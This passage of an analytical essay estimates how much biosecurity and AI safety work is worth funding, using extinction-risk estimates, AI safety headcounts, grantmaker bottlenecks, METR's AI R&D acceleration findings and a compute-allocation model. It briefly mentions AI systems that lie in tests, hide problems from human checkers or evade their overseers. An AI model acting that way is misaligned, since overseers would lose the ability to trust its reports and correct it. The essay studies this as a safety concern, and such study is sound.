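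Millett and Snyder-Beattie based another estimate on laboratory accidents. They started with an earlier analysis, which put the yearly chance of American research on enhanced viruses starting a pandemic at 0.002–0.1%. They multiplied this by four to include other countries and by two to include deliberate misuse, then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction. They had no data for this last figure and deliberately set it low.

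The last method extrapolated from past attacks and wars using a power law, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If there is one biological attack a year, the yearly chance of one that kills more than 5 billion people is about one in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a tenth of such attacks would end in extinction. But no biological attack has come near that size, so there are no events to check the extrapolation against over many orders of magnitude.

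For the cost, they supposed that spending $250 billion over a century to strengthen health systems would remove 1% of the risk. For the benefit, they assumed that humanity would otherwise have about 10¹⁶ years of life ahead of it, or 10 billion people for a million years. If *P* is the chance of extinction over the century, then

$$\text{cost per year of life} = \frac{\$250\text{ billion}}{P \times 0.01 \times 10^{16}}$$

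The last column of the table repeats the calculation for 8 billion people now alive and no future generations.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per year of life, future included | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 2% | $0.13 | $156,000 |
| Power law, terrorism | 0.014% | $18 | $22 million |
| Power law, war | 0.005% | $50 | $63 million |
| Accidents and misuse, high | 0.008% | $31 | $39 million |
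| Accidents and misuse, low | 0.00016% | $1,600 | $2 billion |

The highest estimate of the risk is 12,500 times the lowest, but every cost in the third column is low by the standards of rich countries' health services. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that the risk is worth reducing even on conservative assumptions. They value the future so highly that the disagreement about probability hardly affects their conclusion. Thorstad's objection applies here, because humanity would also have to survive thousands of later centuries to have a million-year future.

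If future generations aren't counted, only the survey's estimate passes the American test of $10 million per life. But the last column leaves out pandemics that kill billions without causing extinction. In the power law for terrorism, such pandemics are nine times as likely as extinction. If the same spending also removed 1% of that risk, the cost would fall from $22 million to about $3.3 million per life, which passes the test. Stronger health systems would also save people from ordinary diseases. A government can therefore justify the spending without valuing the distant future, as long as it counts all the benefits.

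None of the three methods supports the 1% figure, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose as a cautious guess. If the true figure were 0.01%, every cost in the table would be a hundred times higher. The result is also of little help in deciding how many researchers to fund. A budget of $2.5 billion a year would pay for 5,000 researchers at $500,000 each, but improving health systems mostly takes nurses, vets and testing laboratories.

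### When more researchers mean more risk

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, posted the anthrax letters. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a biodefence researcher carried out the attack that led to so much spending on biodefence.

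That spending gave more people access to dangerous germs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2007 that the number of American laboratories at the highest level of containment had risen from five before the attacks to 15, including at least one still being planned. It also found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking all the laboratories at the top two levels, so nobody could assess their combined risk.

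The danger is greatest in research that makes viruses spread more easily to learn which changes to watch for in nature. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby (2014) estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01–0.1% chance of starting a pandemic and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory had done such experiments on bird flu, replied in 2015 that, with its safety measures, an accident there would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

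If ten people work in such a laboratory, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is equivalent to 200 expected deaths per worker per year. In the worked example, where 1,000 people already worked on a 1% risk, the next recruit averted about 115 deaths a year, so a job in the laboratory would do more harm than good unless the research was unusually useful. By Fouchier's estimate, the harm is practically zero. The two sides disagree about how often infections escape from laboratories with strict precautions, and there are few accidents to count because there have been few such laboratories.

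The American government paused funding for some of these virus experiments in 2014, lifted the pause in 2017 and ordered a new one in May 2025. The dispute over them concerns a small part of biosecurity. Improving masks or ventilation adds almost no risk of a dangerous accident, so a funder worried about accidents can hire people for that work without funding the virus experiments.

Secrecy makes the balance harder to judge. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them under the cover of civilian research, who could have been mistaken for biosecurity researchers even though their work increased the risk. Members of the convention are meant to exchange reports each year to ease such suspicions, but by September 2025 no more than 113 of the 189 members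 had submitted one in any year, and nobody inspects the laboratories to verify the reports.

Honest researchers also have reasons for secrecy. Someone who discovers a weakness in a country's defences, or an easier way to make a virus, may do the most good by telling only the few people who can fix the problem. Other scientists then can't check the finding, and a second team may unknowingly repeat the work. A funder who wants to know whether the field is reducing the risk has to rely on reviewers with permission to see the results, most of whom work in the field themselves.

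## AI safety and the counting of a young field

AI safety work aims to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Technical researchers test AI systems, study how they work internally and look for ways to control them, while others work on policy, governance and advocacy. According to the most detailed public count, the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTE) in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025.

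| Type of work | FTE in 2022 | FTE in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

The same person made both counts. For 2025, they looked for organisations with a search engine and an AI research tool, then used staff pages, LinkedIn and publications to guess how many people at each one worked on safety. They found 620 full-time equivalents (FTE) doing technical safety work at 68 active organisations, and 489 FTE doing other safety work at 45 organisations. The largest technical team was the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people. More than half of the technical groups had five or fewer people.

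A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 rises by 21% a year, doubling about every three and a half years. True growth was probably faster. The curve assumes that each organisation always had its 2025 staff, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began. It also implies about 50 people in the field in 2015, although someone who knew the field then remembers at most 30. Growth from 30 to 620 in ten years is 35% a year. The totals in the table grew faster, by 40% a year, but some of that increase came from finding organisations that already existed.

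### Errors in both directions

People who know particular organisations have disputed their entries in the 2025 count.

| Organisation | FTE in the 2025 count | Another estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | About 200 |
| Google DeepMind, technical staff only | 30 | Over 40 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 10 | 18 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 25 | About 6 |

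*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports that Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, gave the figure of 200 during Elon Musk's legal battle with the company. Kolter included the teams that build guardrails, write the rules for how models should behave and investigate problems. Much of that work deals with everyday misuse, so 200 is too high as a count of people working on catastrophic risk, but 25 may well be too low.

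The count also misses several Chinese groups, as well as academics who study how to make AI systems reliable but don't call their work AI safety. It counts too much of the work at broad policy institutes. The Leverhulme Centre studies the ethics and history of AI as well as its dangers, and one of its staff thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

The counts probably miss more people than they wrongly include. The 2025 count raised the estimates for earlier years, partly because it included groups that the 2022 count had missed. One reader inferred that the technical figure was still 50–100% too low, which would mean 930 to 1,240 people instead of 620.

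Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026, but a newer estimate covers the leading companies. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people who keep AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's figures as about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The counts range from about 200 people at OpenAI to two or three at xAI.

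The 2025 count included only 105 people at the same four companies. The companies can't have hired enough safety staff in six months to explain the whole difference, so Olson must have used a broader definition, though Mentat could not find out what it was. Replacing the 105 with Olson's 373 raises the 2025 total to about 1,370. With another year of growth and an allowance for missing academics, 1,500 to 3,000 people probably work on AI safety now. The calculations below use 2,000.

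### Is capability research growing faster?

OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year. The number of machine learning papers has doubled roughly every two years, or about 41% a year. If capability research grows by 35% a year and safety research by 21%, the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers halves in a little over six years. If safety research grows by 40%, the ratio slowly rises. Past growth is therefore too uncertain to show whether the ratio is falling or rising.

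The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers is no clearer. A common estimate in 2022 was that over 100,000 researchers worked on AI capabilities, which would be 50 for each of today's 2,000 safety workers. But most of those researchers apply existing methods to new tasks. If only 10,000 (an invented figure) work to improve the most advanced systems, there are five for each safety worker. The 11,000 employees in Olson's comparison include salespeople and lawyers, so the 3.4% figure is not safety's share of research.

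*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead classifies every publication that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind list on their websites. This avoids arguments about job titles. But companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capability research secret and to publicise their safety research, so the method probably overstates safety's share of their research.

### What holds the field back

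The field has plenty of applicants. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. At MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for the summer programme, which takes about 120 fellows and pairs them with about 100 mentors.

Low acceptance rates exaggerate the number of people turned away, because the same person can apply to many programmes. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten programmes has a 26% chance of getting into at least one. Some programmes also admitted fewer fellows than they had room for, which suggests that many applicants fell short of the standard. But reviewers with thousands of applications can spend little time on each, and even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Reviewers must therefore reject some people who would have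 done well.

Among people who completed MATS before 2025, 80% went on to work on AI safety. If 80% of this year's 2,000 fellows did the same, 1,600 people would enter a field that had 1,100 in 2025. Growth that large is unlikely because MATS is unusually prestigious, some fellows complete more than one programme and are counted twice, and there may not be enough jobs. Next year's headcount will be a good test of whether training places or jobs limit the field's growth.

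A commenter in an online discussion started by tilmanr argued that AI safety has too little money to create enough paid jobs, so extra graduates will lose their skills or leave the field. Funders, however, report a shortage of grantmakers' time. Only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety. They give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and some say they pass up promising projects because they lack the time to assess them.

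These accounts are compatible, since a graduate can't tell whether a foundation has no money or has nobody free to read the application. Suppose 45 grantmakers distribute $300 million a year, enough to employ 1,000 researchers at $300,000 each. At that rate, funding another 1,000 would take another 45 grantmakers. One more grantmaker would matter more than one more researcher, as long as foundations have money left to give.

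Besides research supervisors, organisations struggle to find heads of operations who can run them as they grow. Founders and senior managers often come from research because the training programmes select for it, although a good researcher may be a poor manager. Some specialist skills are also in demand. In nearly half of the AI company vacancies on one job board for the field, employers asked for information security skills.

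There is less evidence on whether the field lacks good problems. Funders' complaints about missed projects suggest it doesn't, but a project that looks promising to a busy grantmaker may still do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. If most of this year's fellows join existing teams and extend existing methods, they will add less than their number suggests, for the earlier reasons about duplication and variety.

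### Testing the claim that the field is too small

The table shows the workforce target that the earlier formula gives for each estimate of AI risk, again assuming that each doubling of the workforce removes 1% of the risk and that each life is valued at $1 million. The first column of results uses the original cost of $3 million per researcher over ten years. The second uses $20 million, which covers $500,000 a year for the researcher, equipment and support, plus $1.5 million a year for computing. The last column is for a donor who would otherwise save 750 lives by spending the $3 million on mosquito nets.

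| Source of the estimate | At $3 million | At $20 million | Instead of nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 study | 6,000 | 900 | 25 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 19,000 | 2,800 | 75 |
| Specialists, 2022 tournament | 150,000 | 22,500 | 600 |
| Ord | 403,000 | 60,000 | 1,600 |
| Concerned group, 2023 study | 1.1 million | 170,000 | 4,500 |

At $3 million per researcher, a field of 2,000 is too small by everyone's estimate. At $20 million, the sceptics' estimate justifies less than half that many researchers, while the superforecasters' still justifies more than 2,000. A donor who would otherwise buy bed nets should want the field to grow only if they put the risk above about 1.3% per decade.

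So the claim that the field is too small is right for most estimates of the risk if the alternative is ordinary commercial or government work, but much weaker if the alternative is a very effective charity. It also depends on the assumption that doubling the field would remove 1% of the risk, which nobody has measured. If a doubling removed only 0.1%, every number in the table would fall tenfold, and even at $3 million each, the superforecasters' estimate would justify only about as many people as the field already has.

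Comparisons with past projects don't help much. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people, but one person worked out the law of universal gravitation.

### A third of the budget

Some proposals set a share of AI research instead of a headcount. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan also reports that safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for research in one week of 2026. If the four companies in Olson's count devoted a third of their staff to safety, they would have about 3,700 people working on it instead of 373.

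The number of researchers would be lower if much of the money went to computing power. "Ethical use" also covers work on bias and privacy, so the proposal doesn't imply that a third of the budget would go to preventing catastrophes.

The argument for a fixed share is that new systems create new dangers, so safety work should grow with capability research. A share is also easier to write into law than a formula containing a disputed probability. But the workforce formula gives a number of people, which rises when a company hires more engineers only if they make the danger larger or bring it closer. If two companies faced the same risk and one spent ten times as much on capability research, a fixed share would require that company to spend ten times as much on safety too, whether or not the extra money could fund useful work.

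Companies could also meet a target by relabelling existing work. As Gan notes, cloud providers can tell whether customers are training models or running them, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

### When safety work speeds up capabilities

Some research advances both safety and capabilities. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method made language models better behaved and helped companies turn them into products such as ChatGPT. Critics conclude that adding safety researchers may speed up the development of dangerous systems.

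A rough calculation suggests that recruiting a safety researcher can help safety even if their work also speeds up capabilities. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 2,000 on safety. If the recruit also adds as much to capabilities as one capability researcher, each year of their work brings dangerous systems forward by one ten-thousandth of a year, or about 53 minutes. The 2,000 safety researchers each lose that time, for a total of a fifth of a researcher-year, while the recruit contributes a whole researcher-year.

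The recruit does net harm only if their work adds more to capabilities than five average capability researchers would. Most projects probably add less, but a method that makes a whole class of products possible could add far more. The break-even point falls as the safety field grows, because each lost minute then means losing more safety work. With 10,000 people each in safety and capabilities, it would be one capability researcher instead of five. Governments lose time too, so the true break-even point is lower than this calculation gives.

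Funders can reduce the problem by choosing projects with less commercial value. Tests for whether a model will deceive its users might speed up development less than a cheaper way to make models follow instructions would. But a developer can use any good test to improve its next model.

Nobody has measured whether safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Astronomers can report the share of large asteroids they have found, but AI safety researchers have no comparable measure of progress. They can show that a training method makes a model lie less often in a test, but not how much that lowers the chance of a takeover, which would involve more capable systems in situations that no test has covered. Counts of papers, fellows and staff measure effort, and all three could double without reducing the risk.

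### When AI does the research

Once AI systems do much of the work, headcount is a poor measure even of effort. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far of how fast this is happening. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models.

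METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5–2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but was much less sure of that than of the acceleration itself.

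On those figures, AI assistance has increased the rate of progress by about 80%, a gain that a count of Anthropic's staff would not show. If progress rises with the square root of effort, Anthropic would have needed more than three times its earlier research effort to get the same gain by hiring.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative on the grounds that it could help other developers. The estimate covers tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it may not extend to messier real-world work. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed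 the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

More code doesn't always mean more progress. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate how much this increases a researcher's total output, and some colleagues disagree with the estimate. Suppose a researcher spends half their time on a project writing code and half deciding what to test and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes 56% as long as before, so output rises by about 78%, and even instant coding would only double it.

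Safety research may gain less from AI than capability research does. A capability researcher can often score a new method automatically, whereas a safety researcher may have to judge whether a model is behaving well or only appearing to. Suppose AI doubles the speed of capability research but makes safety research only 1.3 times as fast. By the time any given level of capability arrives, safety researchers will have done 35% less work than they would have without AI. The field would need 54% more people to make up the difference.

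If AI doubles the speed of both safety and capabilities research, the amount of safety research done before each new capability stays the same. But legislators and courts will have half as long to respond, and new recruits half as long to learn. A headcount should therefore be read alongside other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to computing instead of salaries, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems evade their overseers.

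### Where the computing power comes from

Safety researchers at an AI company need computing power that could instead serve customers or develop stronger models. Gan's model, introduced earlier, addresses which of those two uses should be cut to provide it. The model covers the 18 months from when AI can automate coding to when it surpasses the top human experts. At the start, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, customers get 45% and safety gets 5%.

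Moving computing power from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but moving it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each one. In Gan's main case, moving a unit from capability research cuts the danger by 25% more than moving the same unit from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes available once capability research is finished.

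Which choice loses less in customer services depends on how much of the freed computing power customers could use. The table shows the reduction in danger per unit of customer services lost.

| After capability research ends | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed computing power | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 |

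Gan's main result is that taking computing power from customers causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research only if customers will get more than 63.5% of the computing power once capability research ends. This threshold rises as a regulator allows customers to lose more. In the main case, they may lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months. If they may lose 34.5%, taking computing power from capability research causes the smaller loss, however much customers could use later.

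The answer can also depend on how one company divides its computing spending. According to Anthropic's 2026 figures, at least 73% of that spending is for purposes other than serving paying customers. If most of that is capability research, it exceeds the 64% share at which Gan's answer reverses, and Anthropic should take the extra computing power from capability research.

These results depend on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts advanced AI. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% without extra safety measures, and Gan also tests 25%. Starting from 75%, customer-funded safety research, most of it done early, lowers the chance to 51%. Gan assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, that safety knowledge doesn't go out of date, and that a single company faces a regulator who can see how the company uses its computers. Gan represents rival companies only as a limit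 on delay.

The model also assumes that safety research works well. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, taking computing power from customers would reduce the danger at least as much as taking it from capability research.

Extra computing power has limited effects even in this scenario. Half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Roughly tripling that share, from 5% to 15%, speeds up learning by only 36%. The model doesn't include researchers, so it can't be used to determine whether hiring them would do more.

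### What a human researcher is worth

Automation could make human safety researchers more or less valuable, depending on whether AI systems need people to direct them or can replace them.

Suppose first that people and computing power are both necessary, and that output rises with the square root of each. If the field's computing power quadruples while its staff stays the same, output doubles, and so does the amount the next recruit adds. This assumption fits a laboratory where AI agents run hundreds of experiments and need people to choose the questions and spot misleading results.

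If an AI worker could do everything a human researcher does, adding 10,000 such workers to a field of 1,000 people would make it 11 times as large. Under logarithmic returns, the next human recruit would then be worth one-eleventh as much as before. A funder would do better to buy computing power if it cost less than a salary for the same work.

The field seems closer to the first case now, but employers already want more senior people and fewer juniors, which suggests that AI is replacing some junior tasks. This makes training harder to plan. A graduate who needs three years to become an independent researcher may reach that point after AI systems can do the job. An experienced researcher who can supervise people and AI systems is useful immediately.

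People may also stay valuable as checkers after AI can do the rest of the research. A participant in tilmanr's discussion describes Anthropic as betting on automated safety research. If the company uses an AI system to study whether AI systems are safe, it needs a way to know that that system isn't making mistakes or hiding problems. Another AI system can help, but it may share the same faults. Suppose AI produces 1,000 safety results a month and a person can properly check ten. The company would need 100 people to check them all, and further automation would increase that number until it also made checking easier.

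The workforce formula can handle these cases if *f* and *c* refer to a researcher together with the AI systems they use. But both numbers could change several times within the ten years the worked example covers. A funder hiring now should give more weight to what a recruit can do in the next two or three years than to the total they might contribute over a career, and should expect to recalculate the size of the field as AI improves.
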